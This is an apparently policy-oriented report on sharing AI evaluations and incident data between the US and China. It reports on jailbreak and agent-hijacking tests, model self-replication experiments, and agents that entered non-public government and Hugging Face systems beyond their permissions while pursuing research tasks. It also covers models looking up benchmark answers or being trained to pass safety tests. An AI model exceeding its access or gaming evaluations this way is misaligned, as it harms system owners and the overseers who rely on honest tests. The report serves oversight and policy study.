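Elicitation methods come closest to decisive know-how. They include carefully worded instructions, software tools for the model to use, and sometimes extra training. A technique that doubles a model's score on a hacking test would probably also help it with ordinary programming. But a low score is hard to interpret without knowing how hard the testers tried, because it could reflect a weak model or weak testing. A lab could disclose that its testers spent 200 hours and allowed 50 attempts per task without explaining how they wrote their instructions.

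The most worthwhile subjects for an exchange are also among the most dangerous to discuss in detail. In September 2026 Kimmel, a former American diplomat who works on AI safety, asked 13 experts to rate 12 topics for US-China talks by value and by the chance of progress. Chemical, biological and nuclear threats from AI were among the topics with the highest combined ratings. The experts came mostly from Kimmel's own contacts, so the poll is only a rough guide. Kimmel suggests starting with information that the two sides would lose little by sharing. For evaluations, that would usually mean the results.

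### How a test becomes training material

A typical hacking test has a simulated network to break into and a program that checks whether the attacker succeeded. A developer can also use the test to train a model. The model makes many attempts, the program picks out those that worked, and training makes the model more likely to repeat them. If the model succeeds 2 percent of the time, 1,000 attempts give it about 20 successes to learn from.

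A model that never succeeds learns nothing this way. But testers often give credit for partial progress. The British and American institutes, for example, counted how many of 32 steps Kimi K3 completed. Partial credit makes a test more informative, but also more useful for training, because even a weak model completes some of the steps.

A list of questions is less useful for training a model than a simulated network is. But questions about a pathogen can still reveal which steps experts consider difficult, and an answer key supplies the missing knowledge.

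Sharing a test can also make its results less reliable. On a public set of 40 hacking problems, CAISI found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had looked up a solution online instead of working it out. A developer that has seen the questions in a safety test could train its model to refuse only those requests, which would make the model look safer than it is. The two sides would do better to exchange old or sample questions and keep the current ones secret.

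### Government tests of rival models

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 sets of problems, some public and some it had built privately with universities and other agencies. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published by CAISI's parent agency, NIST, reports that the best American model solved over 20 percent more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

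CAISI also tested whether outsiders could hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in material it read. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely than the leading American ones to follow the hidden instructions. In simulations, some sent fraudulent emails or stole passwords.

The evaluation had a political purpose as well as a technical one. The White House plan that ordered it also told CAISI to look for "malign foreign influence", and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". This is a reason to check which tests were chosen, but it does not make the figures wrong. Anyone can download the DeepSeek models and try the common trick on them. The hijacking figure is harder to interpret, because a ratio of 12 could mean 6 percent against 0.5 percent or 60 percent against 5 percent. Resistance to one well-known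 trick also does not show how well a model would resist a new one.

CAISI's later evaluations also have limits. It estimated Kimi K3's hacking ability from a single set of 41 tasks, so it gave that score a wider margin of error than other models' scores. A 400-point increase on CAISI's scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, which would take a model from solving half the tasks to solving about 91 percent. For GLM-5.2, CAISI used results reported by the developer, Z.ai, alongside its own tests, and Z.ai has an interest in good scores.

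Chinese researchers have tested American models too. In December 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai connected Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 to software tools and told the models to copy themselves. They succeeded in half of the trials with Meta's model and 90 percent of those with Alibaba's. The models were following instructions, though, and copying files that anyone can download is much easier than copying a model out of a guarded data centre.

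In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, tested Chinese and American models for seven kinds of danger, including hacking, deception and help with biological weapons. It found that none had crossed its "red lines", but it could not rule out that most had reached its early-warning level for biology and chemistry. The laboratory set these thresholds itself, so an American agency could reach a different verdict from the same answers.

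These tests show that each side can learn a lot without the other's cooperation, but the two countries do not have equal access to each other's models. CAISI can run an open-weight Chinese model on its own computers, turn off any outside filters and retrain the model to see how easily its safeguards can be removed. Chinese testers can do the same with Meta's models, but not with Claude or GPT.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

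Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly available models in the summer of 2025. Neither company handed over weights; each gave the other access through an API, which lets a program send requests to a model and receive its answers. They also relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models.

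OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI*). Anthropic looked for behaviors including flattery, attempts at self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse (Engadget, *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*).

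The tests found faults in both companies' models. The Claude models refused up to 70 percent of questions when they were unsure of the answer, while OpenAI's models answered more but made up more facts, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Share Models for Joint AI Safety Testing*. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with misuse. It also found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as Claude or better overall, which it would be unlikely to report if it only wanted to embarrass a competitor.

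At about the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, saying OpenAI staff had used it in breach of its terms. But it promised to keep access open for safety testing. So a lab can treat a rival's safety testers differently from the rival's other engineers, even during a dispute.

In 2026 the two companies and their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement to do this again. The Information first reported the plan in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. 华尔街见闻's Chinese summary, *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, gives the proposed terms. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones, and both promised to keep none of the other's data.

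OpenAI and Anthropic abandoned their plan to test each other's models, and the reasons are unknown, according to a podcast cited in Ehsan's *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (2026). Ehsan, a financial writer, suggests two obstacles. A tester could use a model's answers to train its own model (distillation), and a company that released a model after a rival's written warning could face huge legal claims if the model then did harm. Neither explanation is fully convincing. The plan covered models already on sale, so testing would have added little to the risk of distillation, and the companies had already accepted the legal risk in 2025, when they published faults they had found in each other's models. However, a binding contract might have made their lawyers more cautious.

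### What would change if the other lab were Chinese?

Elon Musk proposed in September 2026 that leading American and Chinese companies evaluate one another's models before release (Ruberry, 2026, *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs*). An agreement like the one OpenAI and Anthropic discussed would be much harder to reach between American and Chinese companies.

An American lab could not be sure that its government would let a Chinese team test its models. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline days after announcing them (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Two weeks later the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders against cyberattacks. A Chinese testing team could lose its access just as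 suddenly.

A promise to keep no data would also offer less protection. If OpenAI broke such a promise, Anthropic could sue it in an American court and demand its records, but it would have little hope of doing the same to a company in Beijing. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) also reported that American labs share information through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, to block Chinese distillation. To let a Chinese lab test its models, an American lab would have to make an exception to defences it built partly to keep Chinese labs out.

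The exchange could also be lopsided. OpenAI and Anthropic each gained access to a closed model, but an American lab gains little from API access to Kimi K3 when it can already download the weights. A Chinese lab would have to offer something else, such as access to a closed model or to an open-weight model before release.

Access before release would be especially valuable for open-weight models. Moonshot cannot recall copies of Kimi that people have already downloaded, so a warning is most useful before release. Anthropic can change Claude for every customer if a tester finds a serious flaw after launch. Early access to Kimi would show an American tester how good the new model was only a few weeks before the tester could have downloaded it anyway. Musk's proposal therefore makes more sense for Chinese open-weight models than for closed American ones.

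### How much would 50,000 answers give away?

Suppose a Chinese institute sends an American model 5,000 prompts and asks for ten answers to each. Models often answer the same question differently, so repetition helps catch occasional failures. If a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt 5 percent of the time, ten tries have about a 40 percent chance of revealing it.

The test would produce 50,000 outputs. Anthropic's first report on distillation described more than 16 million exchanges, about 320 times as many. Anthropic later attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, about 3,000 times the number in the test. A limit of 50,000 queries would stop a tester from quietly running a campaign on that scale and would make unusual traffic easier to notice.

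But the number of answers is a poor measure of how much a model can learn from them. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained an Alibaba model on just 1,000 problems with worked solutions from a Google model, and it beat an early OpenAI reasoning model on competition mathematics. They had chosen the 1,000 problems from a pool of about 59,000, and training on the whole pool improved results only a little more. A limit of 50,000 answers therefore doesn't guarantee safety, although the result doesn't show that 1,000 answers can copy a whole model, because the Alibaba model was already strong and the training helped with one narrow kind of task.

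How useful the answers are for distillation also depends on their length and content. A reply to a simple question may run to 100 words, while the record of an AI agent breaking into a simulated network may run to 50,000 and show every step. The model's private reasoning is even more useful. Labs can hide most of it from testers, but a tester looking for deception may need to compare that reasoning with what the model told the user.

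A smaller test is sometimes enough. If 10 percent of a model's answers to such prompts are harmful, 500 randomly chosen prompts, answered once each, would usually give an estimate within about 2.6 percentage points of the true rate. That takes only 1 percent of the outputs. Rare failures take many more answers to find, about 30,000 for a 95 percent chance of seeing one that happens once in 10,000 answers.

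The American lab could also let the institute see the scores but not the answers. A pass or fail for each of the 50,000 outputs would take up about 6 kilobytes and be useless for distillation. The institute would then have to trust whoever marked the answers, unless the two sides could make cheating difficult.

### Ways to test a model without seeing everything

With structured access, the lab and the tester first agree on the model, the subjects and the number of queries. The lab opens accounts for named people, records what they ask and cuts them off if they stray from the plan. The tester can establish how the model answered, but not that customers use the same model, because a dishonest lab could connect the tester to a more cautious version.

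A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to look into. It could let a lab keep its weights secret while a tester keeps the questions secret:

1. The lab and the tester agree on a program that will ask the questions, mark the answers and report only the score. Both inspect it.
2. The lab encrypts its weights and the tester encrypts the questions.
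3. The enclave loads the program, and the chip signs a statement identifying exactly what it has loaded. It signs with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it.
4. The lab and the tester check the statement. If it matches the program they agreed on, each sends the enclave the key to its own encrypted files.
5. The program runs the test, releases the score and deletes everything else.

This works best for fixed questions that a program can mark. A specialist who refines each trick based on the model's last reply has to see the replies. The two sides must also limit repeated tests, because someone who reruns a test with slightly different questions can gradually learn more than any single score reveals.

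Enclaves are at the pilot stage for this purpose. In 2024 Anthropic, the British institute and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried the approach with a small public model instead of a secret one. NIST reports that CAISI has since signed a research agreement with OpenMined. The largest models are harder to test this way. A model the size of Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per weight, so it would need at least 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and the protection would have to cover every chip and the connections between them.

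Enclaves are also weaker against someone with physical access to the computer. In October 2025 American researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract secret keys from recent Intel and AMD enclaves, which they could then use to undermine protection on Nvidia's chips. So neither side should keep the computer in its own building. A guarded site in a third country would help, but Chinese labs would still have to trust American chipmakers. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected back doors in one of its chips. Nvidia denied building any.

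A cryptographic commitment is simpler. A standard program turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called its fingerprint. Changing even one weight produces a different fingerprint, and nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the weights. The tester can publish a fingerprint of the questions before the test, so that nobody can later swap in questions that make the model look worse. If a file is short or predictable, the owner first adds random characters to it so that outsiders cannot use the fingerprint to check guesses about its contents.

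Moonshot could use this method now by letting outsiders test a new model before release and publishing the fingerprint of the tested weights. Anyone who later downloaded the model could check that it was the one that was tested. A fingerprint alone is less useful for a closed model, because customers never receive the weights and so cannot check them.

A zero-knowledge proof can fill that gap by letting a lab prove that a model with a particular fingerprint produced a particular answer, without revealing the weights and without anyone having to trust a chip. These proofs take a lot of computation. In 2024 a system called zkLLM could prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, proofs for all 50,000 outputs would take one such system about 17 months.

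The tester could check a random sample instead. If the lab had replaced 1 percent of the answers, 300 random checks would have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. The lab would have to commit to all its answers before learning which ones the tester had picked. For the small model, 300 proofs would take about three days. If the work grew in proportion to size, 300 proofs for a model with 1.3 trillion weights would take most of a year, so sampling is still impractical for the largest models without far more computers or faster methods.

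| Method | What a tester can establish | What stays hidden | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured access | how a model answered | weights and training methods | in use |
| Secure enclave | that an agreed program tested a particular model | weights, questions and answers | pilots |
| Commitment | that nobody has changed a file | the file's contents | ready |
| Zero-knowledge proof | that a particular model gave a particular answer | weights | too slow for large models |

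For a first exchange, structured access with a few hundred harmless prompts would be enough to show whether the two sides can work together. They could add fingerprints with little extra effort. Enclaves become worthwhile when the tester's questions are too dangerous for the lab to see, or when the model's answers are too valuable for the tester to see.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models in 2025, and their 2026 plan excluded unreleased ones. CAISI also usually starts testing Chinese models once their weights are public. But a lab may use its strongest model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. During that time, the model could help build its successor, or someone could steal it, and the other country would not know what the model could do.

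Two American labs, Anthropic and OpenAI, have committed to giving independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, according to Huamani (2026) in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*. O'Brien reported that the US government set up a voluntary scheme in June 2026 to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release.

The labs are nervous even about these American and British evaluators, so they will not let in one from Shanghai. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) cites Reuters as reporting that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. Ideas under discussion included having lab staff watch the evaluators and forbidding evaluators to work at two labs at once. Anthropic said that evaluators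 it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, while OpenAI said it only removed secret details.

A more realistic arrangement is for each country's evaluators to test its own unreleased models and tell the other side what they find. This fits the parallel approach that Sheehan proposed and Brookings supports. Brookings suggests the two sides might also promise to contact each other between meetings if something urgent comes up. The evaluators could report only whether a model is above or below an agreed danger level, which would reveal less about a lab's lead than an exact score.

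The other side would have to take much of this on trust. Commitments could help a little. A lab could publish the fingerprint of its internal test report today and the report itself a year later, when newer models had overtaken the one it described. Readers could then check that the report hadn't changed, but not that the tests had been honest. An enclave could go further by running a rival's secret questions on the unreleased model and reporting only whether the model passed.

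None of these methods can make a lab submit a model it has kept secret, and a proof about one model provides no evidence about any other model the lab runs. To find an undeclared model, outsiders would need a reliable record of how much computing power the lab had used and for what. Bucknall and colleagues judged in 2025 that methods for checking this were still at an early stage.

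## Can incident data be shared without revealing how a model was built?

In February 1996 a Chinese Long March 3B rocket carrying a communications satellite built by the American company Space Systems/Loral veered off course seconds after launch and crashed into a hillside. China said six people died. Insurers would not cover further launches until independent experts had examined the failure, so Loral led a review with specialists from its American competitor Hughes and from European companies.

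Chinese engineers had already traced the fault to the rocket's guidance unit and blamed a broken wire. The reviewers thought a broken wire did not explain all the flight data and suggested looking at another part of the same unit, where the Chinese engineers later found the fault. In May 1996 Loral sent China a preliminary report without the export licence it needed.

A select committee of the US House of Representatives, chaired by Christopher Cox, concluded in a 1999 report that the review had helped China find the real cause and could make Chinese missiles, as well as rockets, more reliable. Congress had already tightened the rules on satellite exports because of the review.

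How much China gained remains disputed. Loral said the reviewers had only assessed China's own investigation, and a group of Stanford scholars argued that the Cox committee had exaggerated the military benefit. Loral agreed to pay $20 million in 2002 without admitting wrongdoing. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, agreed to pay $32 million a year later. Both settlements concerned missing licences, so they don't show how much harm was done. Long March rockets flew without a failure for more than ten years from late 1996, but China had also tightened its quality control after the crash.

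American officials who assessed the damage in 1998 worried most that China had been exposed to Western methods of diagnosing failures. Learning which part had failed helped China repair one type of rocket, but the way American engineers test competing explanations could help it diagnose every later failure, including a missile's. An AI lab that explains how it traced a fault in a model could give away the same kind of know-how.

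### What nuclear operators tell each other

Warnings from earlier incidents might have prevented the two best-known nuclear accidents of the Cold War. In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, but noticed in time. Nobody told the operators at Three Mile Island about the incident, and in 1979 they made the same mistake with a similar reactor and destroyed it.

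In 1983 Soviet engineers testing a new reactor at Ignalina, in Lithuania, found that inserting the control rods to shut it down could briefly raise its power. The designers promised changes but had not made them by April 1986, when the operators at Chernobyl pressed the shutdown button without understanding the danger. A one-paragraph warning could have described the danger without helping anyone build a reactor.

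Operators from both Cold War blocs founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in May 1989. Nearly every company that runs a commercial nuclear power station now belongs, including those in the United States and China. Members report unplanned shutdowns, failures of safety equipment and near misses, along with the causes and their response. WANO looks for patterns and sends out warnings. Every few years, engineers from other stations visit each plant and check whether its staff have acted on the warnings.

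The reports go only to members, who agree not to pass them on without the plant's consent. This makes it easier to admit a mistake, but outsiders can't check whether members report everything or whether a badly run plant improves.

According to WANO's own figures, its members' reactors had nearly two unplanned automatic shutdowns for every 7,000 hours of operation (most of a year) in 1990. By the 2000s the rate was well below one. Regulators also became stricter in those years, and operators had a financial reason to avoid shutdowns, so WANO was responsible for only part of the improvement.

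WANO also failed to prevent the Fukushima disaster. In 1999 a flood at the Blayais plant in France knocked out pumps and electrical equipment, and the nuclear industry knew about it. The Japanese operator Tepco still left most of Fukushima's backup generators in basements, where the 2011 tsunami flooded them. Like General Motors at its joint factory with Toyota, Tepco had the chance to learn from others but didn't. After the disaster, WANO made its visits more frequent and added emergency planning to them.

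Nuclear operators in China and the United States have reason to be open with each other because they do not compete for customers and because an accident at one station can hurt operators elsewhere. After Fukushima, for example, the German government closed eight of its country's reactors. AI labs can be hurt by each other's accidents too, but they do compete for customers. They also have more design secrets to lose, because they design the systems they run, whereas most nuclear operators bought their reactors from someone else.

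### How aviation protects people who report

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but not those of other airlines.

The American aviation regulator responded by paying NASA to run a confidential reporting system, which opened in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it publishes anything. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually escape a penalty, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The system has collected around two million reports.

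The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) tells its members which plant had a problem but doesn't share its reports with outsiders. NASA's aviation safety reporting system removes identifying details and lets anyone read the reports. It would be hard to hide the source of an AI incident this way, because so few companies build the most advanced models. If a report described an unreleased American agent breaking into a website, most specialists could narrow the source to three or four labs.

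The United States and China already cooperate on investigating plane crashes. International rules let the country that designed an aircraft join the investigation, so American investigators took part when a Chinese Boeing 737 crashed in March 2022, killing 132 people. More than three years later, China had not published its conclusions. Engineers can evidently exchange sensitive crash data even when one government does not want the public to see the findings.

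### The US-China alert channel

*US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026) reported that the US and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to create a direct channel for AI incidents. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, had proposed a "notification mechanism" for incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). His proposal left out chip export controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Leaving them out should make it easier to keep warnings separate from trade bargaining.

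Through a planned alert channel, the US and Chinese governments would promptly tell each other about serious incidents involving their own "superintelligence" models, as the White House prefers to call the most advanced AI. Bessent gave no start date when he described the plan in November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Neither government had said publicly what counts as serious, who would staff the channel, or how the other side should respond to an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). As of 17 November, they had not announced a date for the talks due that month.

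Cold War agreements were more specific. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. An AI version could cover any case where one country's model has entered, or may have entered, the other's important computer systems without permission. Countries would then report the failures most likely to look like an attack without having to disclose most of the embarrassing ones.

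Staffing matters because a warning can reach a government without reaching the people who need it. In January 1995, Russian radar crews spotted a Norwegian research rocket and feared it was an American missile, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was switched on. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews.

An AI alert channel needs engineers who can judge an alert as well as officials who can act on it. According to Brookings, the United States sent technical experts to the two countries' AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. If the alert channel were staffed the same way, an American engineer might send a precise warning to a Chinese diplomat who could not tell whether it was urgent.

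Either side can also refuse to answer. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An AI channel might work better if duty officers exchanged test messages every week, so that using it did not require a political decision during a crisis.

### What must companies report?

Governments can share information only about incidents they know of. So far, the main US reporting requirements come from states, while China relies largely on general cybersecurity rules.

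| Rule | Who must report | What they must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | developers of the largest models | death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control, catastrophic harm, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | large developers of such models | similar incidents | an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
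| China's cybersecurity incident rules, since November 2025 | organisations that run networks in China | attacks, faults and data leaks above a set size | cyberspace regulators, and police in some cases | 1 to 4 hours, with a full report within 30 days of resolving the incident |
| China's vulnerability rules, since September 2021 | makers of software and network equipment | security holes in their products | the industry ministry | 48 hours |

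China's deadlines are much shorter, but its incident rules cover damaged networks rather than misbehaving models. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network and copies two million patients' records. In China, the hospital would have to report this within hours because the leak affects more than a million people. The company that built the agent would not have to report anything unless its own network was affected too. In California, the developer would have to report it, but only if someone had been hurt or the harm was catastrophic. The law defines catastrophic harm as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The theft might therefore not appear in the state's AI records.

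The US and Chinese governments could produce comparable records of individual incidents if they agreed on a short form, though comparing the two countries' incident counts would be meaningless. The form would list the system's permissions and actions, when the incident began, when someone noticed it, the harm done, and whether the danger continues. China's rules already require organisations to report an incident's time, effects and suspected cause.

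Neither country collects incident reports to share with the other. California exempts its reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymous summaries. Someone in each government would have to decide which reports to copy onto the form, and the developer should have a chance to remove training details first.

### One incident at three depths

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model by giving it research questions. One question was how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figures, gained access to a non-public part of a Medicare statistics service, and looked through internal files for the answer. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of the company's account. OpenAI says it found no evidence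 that the model reached anyone's medical records.

OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 55 days after it happened. The company emailed the agency that runs the service 29 days later, on 10 September. Counting from 12 August, a New York-style deadline would have required OpenAI to report by 15 August, and California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 27 August. But California's law probably would not have covered the incident, because nobody was hurt. The incident was probably also too small for China's rules, which would have made the agency responsible for reporting it anyway.

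A useful report could take three forms. The alert below uses only facts that OpenAI or the Australian government has made public.

> During a test on 18 June, an OpenAI agent entered a non-public part of a Medicare statistics website without being told to. OpenAI has found no sign that it reached patient records, but is still checking. The site has a weakness that needs fixing. The named engineer can provide details.

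A rival learns from this that OpenAI has an agent that can get into such a site, but learns nothing about how to build the agent. If the alert includes the date of discovery, the rival also learns that OpenAI took almost two months to notice.

An alert has to go out before all the facts are known, and some of it will be wrong. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI said in its first email that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. In a public statement 18 days later, the company said the model had retrieved some. A government that received the first message would need to get the correction just as quickly.

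The email also went to an inbox for tips from the public. Staff did not open it for almost 36 hours, took until 15 September to confirm the weakness, and told the prime minister's office nine days after the email arrived. A faster warning from OpenAI would have lost some of its value because no duty officer was there to receive it.

An account of the agent's behaviour would help other developers more:

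The agent was looking for public spending figures. It failed to get past the access controls at another health agency, then found a way into the Medicare site that needed no password. It read internal files and wrote some of its own, still looking for the figures. The agent was an unreleased model without the full safeguards used in public products. OpenAI found the activity later, while reviewing old tests.

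A Chinese lab could use this account to check whether its own agents break rules when they get stuck on a harmless task. The lab would also learn something about an unreleased model's abilities and find out that OpenAI trains models on research questions that require searching for public information. OpenAI disclosed all of this in its apology, and competitors could have guessed the training method. The account leaves out how the agent got in. Other developers do not need that detail, and an attacker might use it on similar sites.

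Even the basic facts of an incident can be hard to agree on. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), The Record, a cybersecurity news site, found that the portal had allowed guest access since 2025, so some of what the agent did may have been permitted. Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government had released the activity logs. An incident report should therefore describe each action and avoid words such as "hack" until the evidence is clear.

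OpenAI has not published a full root-cause analysis of the Medicare incident. An invented one might read as follows:

> Training rewarded correct answers and did not penalise the agent for obtaining them without permission. The monitoring software checked for attacks on the company's own systems but not for misuse of outside websites. Engineers compared 12 versions of the reward and found one that cut unauthorised access by 95 percent without lowering the agent's scores on research tasks.

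The first two sentences are warnings that any lab could act on, and they give away little. The third is more valuable to a rival, even without the details, because it confirms that a change to the reward can solve the problem without making the agent less useful. The full comparison of the 12 versions would be close to a recipe for training a better research agent. It would also show how OpenAI investigates such problems, the kind of disclosure that most worried American officials about the rocket review.

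| Depth | Who needs it | What a rival could learn | When to share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | the affected organisation, and governments if it could look like an attack | roughly what the agent can do, and how fast the lab notices trouble | within a day |
| Account of behaviour | developers of similar agents | more about unreleased abilities and training tasks | once the weakness is fixed |
| Root cause: the lesson | safety engineers everywhere | that a common training or monitoring mistake matters | once the lab is confident |
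| Root cause: the investigation | the lab, and perhaps its own government's testers | reward design, failed fixes and methods of diagnosis | not with a rival |

In another case, OpenAI has already disclosed more than how its agents behaved. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, the site that hosts open models, while trying to complete tests of hacking ability. OpenAI did not know until a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems, and that the investigation looked into the role of training.

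One finding from that report is worth sharing. CyberScoop reported that a model's tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions that surround ChatGPT. This matters to anyone who runs a downloaded model without such protections, though the size of the effect may differ for other models. Details of how the agents obtained administrator access are more dangerous to share, because they could help someone steal weights. A lab should publish those details only after it has fixed the vulnerabilities, and perhaps not even then.

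### Why labs and governments might stay silent

A company that admits to an incident risks punishment, and lawyers at other labs probably know it. After the Hugging Face break-in, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI demanding more details, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. Australia is considering a new criminal offence of "failure to prevent", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

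Fines for silence are too small to change this by themselves. Suppose an admission would cost a lab *C* in legal fees and lost business, and exposure of a cover-up would cost it *D*. If the chance of exposure is *q*, a lab that cares only about money reports when

*q × D > C*

If *C* is $20 million and *D* is $100 million, the lab reports only when it expects at least a 20 percent chance that someone will find out. Adding a $1 million fine to *D* lowers that threshold to 19.8 percent. Raising the chance of discovery would do much more, and outside researchers can help with that. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, independently spotted agents probing one of the four Australian sites and two American ones, and linked the agents to OpenAI. Protection for prompt reports, like NASA's for pilots, would also help by reducing *C*. It should not cover companies that wait for months or repeat the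 same mistake.

A lab can also choose a convenient definition of a reportable incident. OpenAI said its agents' activity at one Australian agency did not meet its disclosure thresholds, but it did not disclose all of those thresholds. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that Australia's planned standards would require rapid notice of "misaligned behavior", meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions. That would cover the Medicare incident, but labs are not yet required to give such notice. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the government has accepted a recommendation to consider mandatory reporting, which sets no rule or start date.

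Reports can also help attackers. China's industry ministry shares the security holes that companies report to it with other government bodies, including some with ties to the Ministry of State Security. American officials would therefore hesitate to describe an unpatched one in an alert to Beijing, and Chinese officials have similar reasons to distrust American agencies. The sender can usually avoid this by naming the affected system and leaving out how the agent got in. The system's owner should receive the technical details directly.

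Preventing false alarms may be the best reason to have a channel. MPR News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models also accessed American government websites. An agent looking for a statistic could plausibly end up in a Chinese ministry's computer systems, and Chinese investigators would see an intrusion from American computers. If they then heard nothing for 84 days, as Australia did, they would have good reason to think it was espionage. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, argues that without shared criteria and an agreed response, a technical event could be misread as an attack.

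Prompt notice would make an innocent explanation easier to believe, but a spy agency caught in the act could also blame a rogue AI agent. To make that harder, a lab could deposit a fingerprint of its agents' activity logs with a neutral body every day, using the same kind of file fingerprint that testers can use to check a model. After an incident, the lab could show the relevant log to an agreed inspector, who would check that it matched the fingerprint and that the agent had been working on a harmless task. This would prevent an agency from inventing a log after its agent was caught, though a determined agency could still prepare a false one in advance.

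If the channel carried too many alerts, officials would soon stop reading them carefully. OpenAI's review covered billions of training and test runs. If one run in ten million did something alarming, a billion runs would produce 100 alerts. The two governments should reserve the channel for possible intrusions into each other's important systems and for dangers that are still spreading. Labs can publish accounts of other incidents, with the training details removed, for developers in both countries.

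## What do the two governments permit, and what have they agreed?

US law lets labs share more with Chinese counterparts than the political climate suggests. Most safety research needs no export licence, and whether a lab may share it usually depends more on the recipient than on the content. Chinese law is vaguer. The two governments agreed in 2026 to hold talks on AI, but they have kept adding restrictions between summits.

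### What an American lab may share

The US Commerce Department controls exports of technology, which it defines as the information needed to develop, make or use a product. Its rules don't cover published information, meaning information that anyone can get and freely pass on. An American lab therefore doesn't need a licence to post a paper, a test or even a model's weights online, or to present results at a conference open to the public. The rules also exempt fundamental research, which is scientific work whose results are normally published and whose authors have not agreed to keep them secret for commercial or security reasons.

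The rules cover information that a lab keeps private, but require a licence only in certain cases. The department's list of controlled technologies includes know-how for designing advanced chips, but no general entry for methods of training language models. A lab could probably email its best unpublished training method to a Chinese company without breaking export law. The main exceptions are blacklisted companies and information that the lab knows will help Chinese military intelligence or a programme for weapons of mass destruction. Labs therefore protect their most important AI know-how mostly by keeping it secret.

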